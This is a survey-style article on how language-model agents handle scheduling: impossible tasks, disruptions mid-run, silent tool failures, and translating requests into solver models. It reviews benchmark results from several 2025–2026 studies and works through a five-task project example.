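A better design isn't enough for some models. With Mistral Medium 3.5 as the agent's model, the same method raised the composite score from 32 to 42, but the share of fully correct plans stayed at 1.6 per cent.

### Recognising that no plan exists

Every task in DeepPlanning and AdaPlanBench has a solution, so these benchmarks don't penalize an agent for never giving up. Real requests can be impossible, and this is especially hard to notice for an agent that is still learning the constraints. If the flights it has found are all too expensive, it can't conclude that the trip is impossible until it has also looked at the trains. Once it has every price, adding up the cheapest options may show whether the trip is possible, as it does for a project whose tasks have several modes and share one budget.

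The formal-semantics study included ten tasks that were impossible, most for simple reasons. In one, the destination city has no truck to deliver the packages, and in another, a server's capacity is too low for its traffic. The models identified the task as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). More than half of the offline successes came from a single task in which a robot can never pick up a ball. Only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks ended with a claim that no plan existed.

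Models do better when the contradiction is in the request itself. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 100 ordinary tasks in four ways to make 400 impossible ones, and gave them to 12 models. A language model judged the answers, so the scoring is less exact than a check against a formal model. The table shows how often models refused.

| Model | Contradictory constraints (%) | Missing information (%) | Missing tool (%) | Missing image or video (%) |
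|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |
| Average of 12 models | 72 | 33 | 36 | 47 |

GPT-4o refused 78 per cent of the contradictory requests, but it recognised at most four of the ten impossible tasks in any setup of the formal-semantics study, where it had to infer the impossibility from the rules and the starting situation. Agents that learn their constraints from tools mostly have to make the same kind of inference, because no single output contains the contradiction.

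Failing to recognize an impossible task can also do harm if the agent is already acting. In the formal-semantics study, about nine in ten of the online attempts that made this mistake ended with an action that broke the rules.

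## Agents whose schedule is disrupted while it runs

A plan can also fail because conditions change after the agent has started. A machine may break down, a delivery may come late, a customer may add an order or a tool may stop responding. The agent then has to notice the change, work out which remaining tasks it affects and decide what to do next, as the executive had to in the disturbed five-task project.

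A realistic test of how agents handle disruption needs tasks with durations, because otherwise a delay has no effect. The tasks need to share limited resources, because otherwise a delay affects only the tasks that wait for the late one. Something the agent learns during the run, usually from a tool's output, also has to make its current plan infeasible, because otherwise the agent can ignore the new information and end up with only a somewhat worse schedule.

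### A simulated factory

*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) is the test closest to classical scheduling. It simulates a flexible job shop, where a task can run on any of several machines. A typical instance has ten machines in four groups and three types of job, with about four tasks per job. Jobs arrive throughout the run. Machines break down or stop for maintenance, tasks take more or less time than expected, and customers cancel orders or change due dates.

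A scheduler may look good in such a test only because few machines happened to fail. Cao and colleagues therefore set targets for each instance, such as how busy the machines should be and how much capacity breakdowns should take away. The first target determines how often jobs arrive. If ten equally fast machines should be busy 80 per cent of the time and each job takes 40 hours of work, one job has to arrive every five hours on average.

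A program generates a random series of events, measures it and edits it, for example by removing a job or lengthening a breakdown, until it comes close to the targets. Of the edited instances, 84 per cent met a loose overall standard, and 48 per cent also had every measure within its own tolerance.

Each instance also gets a difficulty score, which combines congestion, time pressure, the size of the factory and the amount of downtime. Congestion follows a formula from the theory of queues:

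C = u / (1 − u) × (1 + (a + p) / 2)

Here u is the share of time the busiest group of machines is working, and a and p measure how irregular the arrivals and the task durations are. The first factor is 1 when u is 0.5, 9 when u is 0.9 and 19 when u is 0.95. A factory with little spare capacity takes a long time to catch up after a breakdown, so its queues grow quickly.

The score does give some indication of how much scheduling matters. Cao and colleagues found that a scheduler that chooses at random took an average of 694 time units longer than the best fixed rule in the fifth of instances with the highest scores, and 147 longer in the fifth with the lowest.

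### What the model decides

The simulator pauses whenever the scheduler has to choose what to run next. It gives the scheduler a snapshot of the factory and a list of possible actions, such as starting a particular task on a particular machine, and resumes once the scheduler picks one. Dispatching rules work the same way, so Cao and colleagues could compare them directly with language models.

The list contains only valid actions, so a model can't start a task before its predecessor has finished or put it on a broken machine. It doesn't have to notice the breakdown, because the simulator has removed the choices that depended on that machine. It also can't reach a dead end, since a late job still counts as finished. The test therefore measures how well a model chooses among feasible options, but not whether it can keep a schedule feasible, which was the main difficulty in the tests of direct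 generation.

Cao and colleagues varied how much the model knows when it chooses.

| Level | Information |
|---|---|
| 1 | The state of each machine, when it will next be available, and the expected duration of each task |
| 2 | Level 1, plus queue lengths, how much time each job has to spare, and counts of events such as breakdowns |
| 3 | Level 2, plus scores for likely bottlenecks and the targets that the generator used |

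### Language models against dispatching rules

Cao and colleagues compared ten language models with 24 dispatching rules on 70 instances chosen to cover a wide range of conditions. The rules combined eight ways to choose the next task with three ways to choose a machine. All ten models had level 1 information and answered without writing out their reasoning first. The table shows how much longer the schedules were, on average, than the best schedule any method found for the same instance. The standard error indicates how far chance alone is likely to move the average.

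| Scheduler | Average excess length (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| Best rule | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.65 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.93 | 0.25 |
| Median rule | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Worst rule | 51.52 | 3.88 |

The best language model, Qwen3-8B, and the best rule performed too similarly to tell which was better. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.53 points in favour of Qwen3-8B to 0.39 points in favour of the rule. Larger Qwen models did no better than Qwen3-8B, though differences of this size may also be due to chance.

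The comparison slightly favours the rules, because Cao and colleagues picked the best one after seeing how all 24 performed on these instances, whereas a factory has to choose in advance. All ten models were at least as good as the median rule and did far better than the worst, which takes the shortest task first and gives it to the machine that can do it fastest. That rule probably does badly because it keeps sending work to the fastest machines while others stand idle. But a factory can also avoid bad rules by trying all 24 in a simulator, which takes far less computation than asking a language model at every decision.

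Cao and colleagues conclude that current models imitate good rules and don't improve on them, but their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. They tested mostly small or fast models from 2025, and gave them the least information and no written reasoning. They tested none of the frontier models of late 2026.

Makespan also makes the differences between schedulers look smaller. When jobs keep arriving, no schedule can end before the last job has arrived and gone through its tasks. Suppose this takes until hour 990 at the earliest. If one scheduler finishes at hour 1,000 and another at hour 1,010, the second has delayed the last job twice as long, but its schedule is only 1 per cent longer. Makespan also ignores due dates and priorities, so a model could neglect every urgent order without doing worse in this comparison.

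### Whether more information hurts

Cao and colleagues' most surprising claim is that models schedule worse when given more information, which they call the observability paradox. The claim is based on a second experiment that varied the model's information and method. The last column gives the 95th percentile across instances.

| Information and method | Average excess (%) | Standard error | Median (%) | 95th percentile (%) |
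|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, direct answer | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 3.27 |
| Level 1, with tools | 2.03 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 4.27 |
| Level 2, written reasoning | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.01 |
| Level 3, written reasoning | 1.66 | 1.02 | 0.35 | 2.92 |

On average, the schedules at level 3 were 1.66 per cent longer than the best ones, compared with 0.65 per cent at level 2. The difference of about 1.0 points is roughly equal to the standard error at level 3, so the averages don't show that level 3 is worse. The medians differ by only 0.1 points.

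A single bad schedule would explain nearly all of the difference. If one of the 70 instances at level 3 had a schedule 71 per cent longer than the best, it would add about 1.0 points to both the average and the standard error. The other 69 would then average about 0.65 per cent, the same as at level 2. A few moderately bad schedules would fit the figures less well, because they would raise the average more for the same standard error.

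The same arithmetic fits the other methods. When Cao and colleagues also had the model review its own choice before acting at level 2, the average was 1.7 per cent with a standard error of 1.02, which again suggests one very long schedule. When the model instead took a majority vote among several answers, the figures were 2.7 and 1.51, which suggests two. Level 2 with plain written reasoning seems to be the only one of these settings that avoided such a failure. A schedule 70 per cent too long would matter a great deal to a factory, but one or two cases in 70 are too few to show which prompts cause such failures.

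Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the paradox. They gave Qwen3-8B the level 2 information with meaningless padding, with the generator's targets or with the bottleneck scores, and in a separate comparison they changed the formatting of level 3. On the 42 instances with complete results, none of these changes made the schedules more than 0.2 per cent longer on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest increase on a single instance was 4.6 per cent. They do not report the most direct comparison, level 3 against level 2, although one of the prompts was meant for it. They conclude only that richer information occasionally produces a bad schedule.

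Between levels 1 and 2, however, the median excess fell from 0.63 to 0.25 per cent, so some additional information probably helped. The model also began to write out its reasoning, which may account for part of the gain.

Another reason level 3 might not help is that the bottleneck scores and the generator's targets describe the factory in general, and a model already learns at level 1 when each machine will next be free. In the disturbed five-task project, the useful fact at hour 3 was more specific, that two workers would leave at hour 5.

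Tools made no clear difference either. One let the model look up details about an action, and another estimated when the job would finish if the model chose that action. The average was 2.0 per cent with tools and 1.9 per cent with written reasoning alone at the same level. Using the tools took 12.6 million tokens over the whole test, compared with 4.0 million for written reasoning alone.

### When time passes while the agent thinks

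In Cao and colleagues' simulated factory, the clock stops while a model decides. A real factory keeps running, so a slow decision can leave machines idle or arrive after the situation has changed again.

A case study in *Praxist* (2026), also set in a flexible job shop, gives the scheduler two seconds to replan. Each new order, machine failure or repair triggers a new plan for all tasks that have arrived but not started. The study's baseline is a neural network with about 2 million parameters, roughly two thousand times smaller than Qwen3-4B, the smallest language model in Cao and colleagues' comparison. Two seconds leaves little time for written reasoning. The large model that chose steps in *LLM-as-Scheduler* needed 19 seconds for each decision.

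Gaia2, a 2026 benchmark for general-purpose agents, also has an environment that keeps changing while the agent works. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) explains that Gaia2 and similar tests mainly measure how quickly an agent responds. Time matters in these tests because of the agent's own delays, whereas in a factory, tasks have durations of their own and compete for machines.

Replanning quickly can also conflict with replanning well. If an agent learns of the staff shortage in the five-task project at hour 3 but thinks for an hour while the crew follows the old plan, the project takes 17 hours instead of 15, however good its reasoning is.

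### Family dinners and disrupted job shops

*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) describes everyday planning problems, several of which include disruptions. In one, three cars must take passengers to an airport while traffic slows or a road closes. In another, a disaster-relief team has to deliver supplies when a road is blocked, fuel runs short or a hospital suddenly needs medicine.

A family dinner in suburban Boston illustrates how a disruption works. Sarah is at home and has to serve dinner at 18:00. The turkey needs four hours in the oven, and someone must stay with it. James lands at 13:00 and rents a car. Emily lands at 14:30 and needs a ride. Michael arrives by car at 15:00, and Grandma also needs to be picked up. The airport is an hour from both the house and Grandma's, which are half an hour apart.

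At 10:00, James learns that his flight will land at 16:00 instead of 13:00. Geng and Chang report that systems based on language models don't react until 13:00, wasting three hours of notice.

However, the wasted hours do no harm given the problem's travel times. Michael can fetch Grandma between 15:00 and 16:00. Emily waits at the airport until James lands, and they can be home soon after 17:00, depending on how long the car rental takes. Sarah stays with the turkey from 14:00. Nobody has to act before 13:00, so early notice makes no difference. To test how quickly a planner reacts, the problem would need a task that is possible at 10:00 but not at 13:00.

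When a road closes before a wedding, the planner has to know where each car is at that moment, because a car that has already passed the closure can carry on. Geng and Chang argue that language models struggle with this because they are stateless, meaning they keep no memory between calls. The software around the model can supply that memory, for example by recording every departure or giving the agent a tool that reports each car's location.

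The measured results in the main text of the first version come from an airport problem without disruptions. Two cars can collect two passengers each and drive 87 kilometres in total. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both sent a third car, which brought the total to 123 kilometres. Their plans were feasible, since all the passengers arrived on time, but the total distance was 41 per cent longer than necessary.

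The benchmark's later data set is much closer to classical scheduling. It has 418 job-shop instances, according to the *REALM-Bench* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

| Tier | Instances | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 109 | Standard job shops without disruptions |
| J2 | 109 | The same job shops with disruptions |
| J3 | 100 | 200 jobs and 50 machines, without disruptions |
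| J4 | 100 | Instances as large as J3, each with several disruptions |

The disruptions include machine breakdowns, power outages and late supplies. Tiers J2 and J4 therefore have all three features of a realistic test: tasks take time, they share machines, and an event can make the current schedule infeasible. Comparing the same job shops with and without disruptions can also show how much a disruption worsens the results.

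The files list each instance's disruptions alongside its tasks, so whether they test an agent's reactions depends on how researchers use them. If the agent reads the whole file in advance, a breakdown is a known period of downtime, like those in R-ConstraintBench. To test reactions, the software has to withhold each event from the agent until it happens.

Geng and Chang's revised version of August 2025 compares language models with dispatching rules and learned schedulers. The language models listed are GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. *ALAS* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses disrupted job shops of the same kind to test a system of agents that repairs schedules.

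### Changes that break a plan halfway

Hui and colleagues tested newer models on a broader range of disruptions, but their tasks have no schedule to optimise. The 227 tasks come from requests that users might make of an agent, such as buying the cheapest flight. Each has a hidden trigger that changes the environment when a condition becomes true, for example by raising a price, closing a route or disabling a tool.

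Suppose three flights cost 180, 200 and 210 euros, and the cheapest rises to 220 while the agent is preparing to book it. The booking would still succeed, so the agent gets no error message. To buy the cheapest flight, as the user asked, it has to notice the new price, compare all three flights again and book the one for 200.

Language models wrote most of the simulated environments, so Hui and colleagues checked each task in several steps. One agent wrote a plan that ignored the trigger, and another carried it out to confirm that the trigger fired and that the plan then failed. People reviewed the tasks that passed. Program checks compare the final state with the goal. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

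The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model, followed with 32.2 per cent, while GPT-5.4 mini reached 12.9 per cent. When Hui and colleagues removed the disruption triggers and reran four of the models, all four did better and their ranking changed, so a test without disruptions is a poor guide to which agent handles them best.

The best model solved fewer than half of the tasks, even when one success in eight attempts counted as solving a task. The unsolved tasks may be too hard for current agents, or some of the automatic checks may reject valid solutions, and repeated failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

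Models handled expired time windows and simple shifts of resources fairly well, but they did badly when they had to reorder priorities, when one failure caused others, and when work had to pass from one place or person to another at the right time. These harder cases most resemble scheduling, because a change in one task affects several others.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and found three common mistakes:

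- Agents kept following the old plan after the world had changed. One kept trying a route that was no longer open.
- Agents misunderstood why something had failed. One treated a legal restriction as a technical fault and tried to work around it.
- Agents changed the plan but didn't check the result. One moved resources successfully without noticing that they still didn't meet the full demand.

PLANEX1 guarded against the first mistake by running checks before every step, but these checks require a list of the facts each step depends on, which a language-model agent usually doesn't write down. The third mistake is like booking an affordable hotel without adding its price to the cost of the flight.

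Hui and colleagues trained a small model on successful attempts by agents, after a language model had edited out blind retries and other wasteful steps and added checks after each change. The small model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, succeeded on 10.6 per cent of the tasks before training and 25.1 per cent after. When trained on the unedited attempts, it reached 23.1 per cent and made more than twice as many tool calls. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the result to 27.2 per cent, which is close to some much larger open models but below Claude Opus 4.6.

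Much of this gain came from impossible tasks, where success rose from 10.0 to 61.1 per cent. The overall rate rose by 14.5 points, so the solvable tasks must have improved by less than that. The training and test tasks came from the same process, so the model may have learned habits that suit this benchmark better than other settings.

### Explicit and silent tool failures

A tool can also disrupt the schedule. An explicit failure returns an error, such as "not found" or a timeout. A silent failure returns an answer in the right format with the wrong content. For example, a stock system that updates late may report a negative number of items.

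In the five-task project, suppose the agent asks a staffing tool at hour 3 how many workers will be available. If the tool returns an error, the agent can ask again or phone the site manager, learn of the coming shortage and do D first. If the tool instead returns an old roster with three workers, starting C looks fine, so the agent starts it and the project ends two hours later than it could have.

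*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle both kinds. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A typical task is to find a share price, convert it into euros and email it. Each task runs once without failures and once with each of four types of failure. A failure is explicit or silent, and either temporary, so that calling the tool again works, or permanent.

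The tasks also differ in the number of ways around a failure. In the simplest, the calls form a single chain. In others, the agent can replace a tool with an equivalent one, or replace several calls with a different series. Where tools are interchangeable, the failure affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. If a tool in a single chain fails permanently, the agent should stop and report that the task can't be completed.

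For three of the nine models, the table shows the percentage of tasks each one completed. "Warned" means that the prompt said tools might fail and suggested how to recover.

| Model | No failure | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
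| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | – | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points when a tool returned a temporary error, although calling the tool again would have worked. With the warning, it lost almost nothing. Silent failures did far more damage, and without the warning none of these three models completed a tenth of the tasks.

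Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from failures they encountered, whether or not they went on to complete the task. Recovery includes retrying successfully, finding another route or giving up when no route exists. With the warning, agents recovered from 81 per cent of temporary errors and 38 per cent of permanent ones. When failures were silent, they recovered from about 28 and 18 per cent respectively. The gap between explicit and silent failures averaged 37 percentage points across the temporary and permanent cases.

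Temporary errors may do more harm in a schedule than the recovery figures suggest, because ToolMaze has no durations. A retry in ToolMaze uses one of the 25 steps an agent may take. In a schedule, the failed call may have occupied a machine for an hour, and the retry will occupy it for another. It can then be best to start a different task and retry later, a choice that ToolMaze doesn't test.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting only partly solves the problem, and that agents that are warned still complete fewer tasks when tools fail silently. But the warning raised Gemini's success rate on temporary silent failures from 6.8 to 43.3 per cent, which suggests that the model could often recognise a wrong answer but didn't check for one unless the prompt told it to.

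A warning may also make an agent waste calls checking correct answers, or reject those answers. The experiment doesn't measure this, because the runs without failures all used the ordinary prompt. One model's success differed by 3.5 points between the two sets of those runs, so small differences in these results may be due to chance.

Larger models were better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovering from failures. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without failures and 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from several developers are too few to establish a general trend, since they differ in training as well as size.

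Some silent failures are much easier to detect than others. A plausibility check will catch a negative number of items, but an outdated staff roster looks normal, so the agent needs a second source or a time stamp showing when the roster last changed. It can't check everything this way, so it makes sense to check the facts that would do the most harm if wrong, especially before an action that it can't undo.

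### The three features compared

In a simulated job-shop task in *MAPLE* (2026), updates arrive in stages and can change due dates, priorities or the cost of running a machine. They never change which machines are available or how long tasks take, so any feasible schedule stays feasible. The task also tests memory, because one update raises the cost of "the machine from the earliest cost-rate note", which the agent has to identify from what it read earlier. Other stages report nothing new, and the agent only has to confirm that its schedule is still good.

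Machines break down in the manufacturing test in *CASCADE* (2026). A machine that fails while working destroys the product it holds, and repairs take 1,000 to 1,500 time steps on average. The system replaces only the shortest affected part of the schedule. An ordinary heuristic finds the earliest gap for each replacement task and may move at most one task that is already scheduled. This keeps most of the old schedule, but it can miss a better schedule that requires moving two tasks.

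| Test | Tasks with durations | Shared resources | Events can make the plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DynaSchedBench* | Yes | Machines | Yes, but the simulator removes invalid choices |
| *REALM-Bench*, tiers J2 and J4 | Yes | Machines | Yes |
| *Praxist*, job shop | Yes | Machines | Yes |
| *CASCADE*, manufacturing | Yes | Machines | Yes |
| *MAPLE*, job shop | Yes | Machines | No |
| STT-Arena | Mostly as time windows and deadlines | In some tasks | Yes |
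| ToolMaze | No | No | Yes |

None of the following tests shows how a frontier model of late 2026 handles a schedule with durations and shared resources when a tool output makes it infeasible. STT-Arena and ToolMaze, the tests with clear results for 2026 language models, don't require a schedule. Among the job-shop tests, Cao and colleagues' simulator checks feasibility for the model, and REALM-Bench lists only older models. *Praxist* allows two seconds per plan, and in *CASCADE* a heuristic sets the start times.

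Cao and colleagues' simulator would need only a few changes to fill this gap. The agent would have to work out for itself which actions are valid and learn about breakdowns from tool calls, some of which return outdated information. Some jobs would need firm deadlines, so that a poor response could leave no feasible schedule. The simulated clock would also have to run while the agent thinks.

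## Handing the schedule to a solver and solving again after each change

A solver such as CP-SAT finds good schedules and can prove that they are optimal, but it needs the problem in a formal notation. A language model can read a request in ordinary words, but it often breaks constraints when it writes the start times itself. In many systems, the model therefore translates the request into a formal problem, a solver searches for a schedule, and a checker tests the schedule against the constraints. When a tool output changes the situation, the system updates the formal problem and runs the solver again.

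### Proposing plans and checking them

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for pairing language models with reliable programs. They argue that language models can neither plan reliably nor check plans. In their tests, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. The results got worse when they changed the names of the actions and objects, although names make no difference to a classical planner. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers didn't help, and on a graph-colouring puzzle it rejected correct answers it had already found.

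The LLM-Modulo framework is a loop. A language model proposes a plan, and programs called critics test it. Some critics check whether the plan is correct, for instance whether it respects the timing and resource limits. Others evaluate its style and may themselves be language models. A controller collects the problems they find and adds them to the next prompt. The loop ends when the plan passes every correctness check or the attempts run out.

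Any plan that passes is therefore correct, provided the critics' rules describe the real problem. But the loop may never produce a plan, because the model has to come up with one. On Blocks World, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the loop solved 82 per cent of the problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10 per cent in a version with misleading names.

Kambhampati and colleagues object to using the model only to translate problems for a solver, because a solver can handle only what its notation can express and its search may take too long. Critics, which check proposed plans, are also easier to combine than solvers. For example, a travel planner can add a budget critic without changing the one for opening hours.

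These objections are weaker for scheduling. CP-SAT can express job shops, projects with several modes, budgets and deadlines, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. Critics that only test proposals also can't show that a schedule is optimal or that none exists. If the disturbed five-task project has to end by hour 14, they will reject every proposal until the attempts run out, whereas a solver can prove that the deadline can't be met.

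The claim that language models can't plan is also outdated. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) compared them with classical planners on 360 newly created tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234, while the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini did worse when the task descriptions hid the meaning of the names, but it stayed competitive with the best planners. These were classical planning tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well models handle shared resources. Because the study counted a plan only after a validation program had accepted it, the results weaken the case for a separate planner more than the case for a separate checker.

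### Writing solver code

The most direct way to use a solver is to have the model write a program that calls it. Sharma and Sharma tested nine models this way on SCHEDBench, their collection of standard scheduling instances written in everyday language. They ran each program and checked the schedule it printed. GPT-5.4 did best, and the table compares its solver code with the schedules it generated directly for the same 470 instances.

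| Instances | Number | Direct generation, % feasible | Solver code, % feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shops | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Projects, several modes | 100 | 1 | 42 |
| Projects, one mode | 100 | 0 | 13 |
| Nurse rosters, INRC | 69 | 56.5 | 44.9 |
| Nurse rosters, NSPLib | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| University timetables | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 470 | 8.5 | 39.6 |

The solver can't be the reason for the failures on the NSPLib rosters. These cover only 25 nurses and seven days, and GPT-5.5 wrote feasible rosters for 91 per cent of them without a solver. GPT-5.4 failed on all 80, which suggests that it misread the same rule or output format every time, since scattered mistakes would probably have left a few rosters without errors.

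Six of the nine other models produced fewer feasible schedules with solver code than by direct generation. The share of feasible schedules fell from 10.2 to 0.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 and from 34.7 to 14.6 per cent for Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters. These models had to get both the scheduling problem and the details of a programming library right.

### A small language for schedules

In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tried to remove the programming from the task by designing SDDL, a language with only seven kinds of statement.

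| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `task` | A unit of work, with a duration or a list of modes, and its resource needs |
| `resource` | A machine, a renewable resource or a consumable resource |
| `before` | One task must finish before another starts |
| `no_overlap` | A resource handles one task at a time |
| `conflict` | The listed tasks can't share a time slot |
| `not_at` | A task can't run at a given time |
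| `penalize` | A quantity to minimise, such as the makespan, and its weight |

A program in SDDL is a plain list of these statements. It has no loops, formulas or variables. This is the five-task project with three workers:

```
resource("workers", capacity=3)
task("A", duration=3, demands={"workers": 2})
task("B", duration=2, demands={"workers": 1})
task("C", duration=4, demands={"workers": 2})
task("D", duration=2, demands={"workers": 2})
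task("E", duration=3, demands={"workers": 1})
before("B", "C")
before("A", "D")
before("C", "E")
before("D", "E")
penalize("makespan", weight=1)
```

In the tests, each task also had a label with its original name so that a program could put the names back into the answer.

An ordinary program, the compiler, turns this list into a CP-SAT problem. It creates the start and end times and sets an upper limit of 14 hours, the length of the schedule that runs the tasks one at a time. It also chooses the constraint for each resource, so the model has to identify which kind of resource the text describes but not how CP-SAT represents it. A renewable resource has a `capacity`, and tasks list what they need under `demands`. A consumable resource has a `total`, and tasks list what they use up under `consumes`.

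The test used 300 of the SCHEDBench instances, 100 job shops and 200 projects. These are the percentages of feasible schedules:

| Model | Direct generation | Solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.7 | 21.7 | 55.3 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3 | 7.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.3 | 3.7 | 23.3 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 1.3 | 2.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 53.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 56.7 | – |

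With SDDL, Qwen 3.5 27B came close to the best results of much larger models. It solved 107 instances on which its own solver code had failed, and failed on six that the code had solved. Much of the gain came from fewer broken programs. With ordinary solver code, 62.7 per cent of this model's attempts ended without a schedule to score, compared with 16.0 per cent with SDDL. Each model had a single attempt, so SDDL's advantage may be smaller for an agent, which can normally see the error message and fix its program. Sharma and Sharma didn't try SDDL on the largest models, so GPT-5.5 might gain less from it or nothing.

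GPT-5.5 was slightly less likely to produce a feasible schedule with solver code than without it, but the median optimality gap of its feasible schedules fell from 36.7 per cent to zero. The median gap was also zero for all four models that used SDDL. Each model solved different instances, so the medians cover different sets, but a solver that receives the right problem usually finds a very good schedule.

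SDDL helped Qwen 3.5 27B least on projects with one mode, where the model reached 17 per cent, compared with 53 on projects with several modes and 96 on job shops. The single-mode projects had up to 120 tasks, while those with several modes had up to 30. Copying a long list of precedence constraints leaves many chances for error. If a model copies each of 200 constraints correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, it gets the whole list right in 37 per cent of projects. Some job shops had even more tasks, but there each step follows the previous step of the same job.

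### Errors that a solver can't detect

Sharma and Sharma read a sample of the failed SDDL programs to find the causes. In 19 of the 36 they could classify, the model had listed every task but dropped or garbled some precedence constraints. In another six, it referred to a real task that it had not declared. In one program, the model confused "Waste Removal Planning" with "North Waste Removal Planning" and declared only the latter. A compiler can reject a program that mentions an undeclared task, but it cannot detect a missing constraint from the program alone.

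The five-task project shows what a solver does with a faulty translation.

| Error in the translation | What the solver can return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `before("B", "C")` is missing | B 0–2, C 0–4, A 4–7, D 7–9, E 9–12 | C starts two hours before B ends |
| The crew is a `no_overlap` resource, like a machine | All tasks one after another, 14 hours | Feasible, but two hours too long |
| The crew is a consumable resource | "No schedule exists", because the tasks need eight workers in total | A possible project looks impossible |
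| The objective is the makespan, but the customer wants C as early as possible | The order A, D, C, with C ending at hour 9 | Feasible, but C could end at hour 6 |

In each case the solver's answer is correct for the problem it received. It can prove that the schedule without the B–C constraint is optimal, and the 12-hour makespan is correct for the real project. Nothing in the solver's output would make a user suspicious.

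A checker catches such errors only if it has its own source for the constraints. In the benchmark, the checker compares every schedule with the original instance and ignores what the solver reports. It would reject the schedule in which C starts too early but accept the 14-hour schedule, which breaks no constraint. An ordinary user has no formal instance to compare with, and a checker that works from the model's translation will miss whatever the model left out. A person or a program has to compare the translation with the request. For example, the agent could list the precedence constraints in plain words for the user to confirm, or another model could translate the same text so that the two translations can be compared.

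Translation is much more reliable when most of the formal model already exists. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate only goals, which video-game testers had written in informal language. All six were correct more than 92 per cent of the time, and the best reached 96 per cent. The remaining errors came from ambiguous wording and things the existing model couldn't express. So a system that updates one part of a project's formal model after each event has an easier job than one that translates the whole project again.

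*NL ⇒ Schedule* (Liao, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against using a solver. It tested nine models on 240 pairs of descriptions and schedules that the team built from real-world materials. The models' main weakness was what the paper calls procedure grounding, roughly working out from the text what the steps are and how they fit together. The team's own system, Mans, divides the work among several language-model agents and performed about as well as six methods that combine a model with a solver. Liao and colleagues argue that those six methods are fragile because they depend on code for a particular solver.

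This result is easier to understand if most errors come from misreading the text. Methods with and without a solver both have to find the steps and their order, so either will fail if the description is misread. When the reading is correct, a solver still has an advantage because it can prove that a schedule is optimal or that a deadline is impossible to meet.

### Solving the disturbed project again

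In the disturbed five-task project, A and B ended at hour 3 and C is about to start. A staffing tool then returns the message "Two of your three workers are needed elsewhere from hour 5 to hour 8". A system that keeps a formal model of the project could respond in five steps.

1. **Read the tool output.** The language model turns the message into a change to the formal problem: two workers fewer from hour 5 to hour 8.
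2. **Update the state.** A program records that A and B are finished and sets hour 3 as the earliest start for the other tasks. It also adds a dummy task that occupies two workers from hour 5 to hour 8. This allows a solver that assumes a fixed number of workers to represent the shortage.
3. **Check the remaining plan.** In the old plan, C is running at hour 5, when C and the dummy task together need four workers. The plan is no longer feasible.
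4. **Solve again.** The solver receives C, D, E and the dummy task. It moves D ahead of C, which gives the 15-hour schedule, and proves that no schedule ends sooner.
5. **Act.** The agent starts D, records the start in the formal state and tells whoever was expecting C. It then waits for the next event.

The agent needs a language model only to read the message, and ordinary code could do even that if the tool returned a table of the number of workers for each hour. But a reading error carries through to the final result. Suppose two workers will be away, but the model reads the message as saying that two will be available. The old plan then passes the check, since C and D need two workers each and never overlap. The agent starts C, has to abandon it at hour 5, and the project takes 17 hours.

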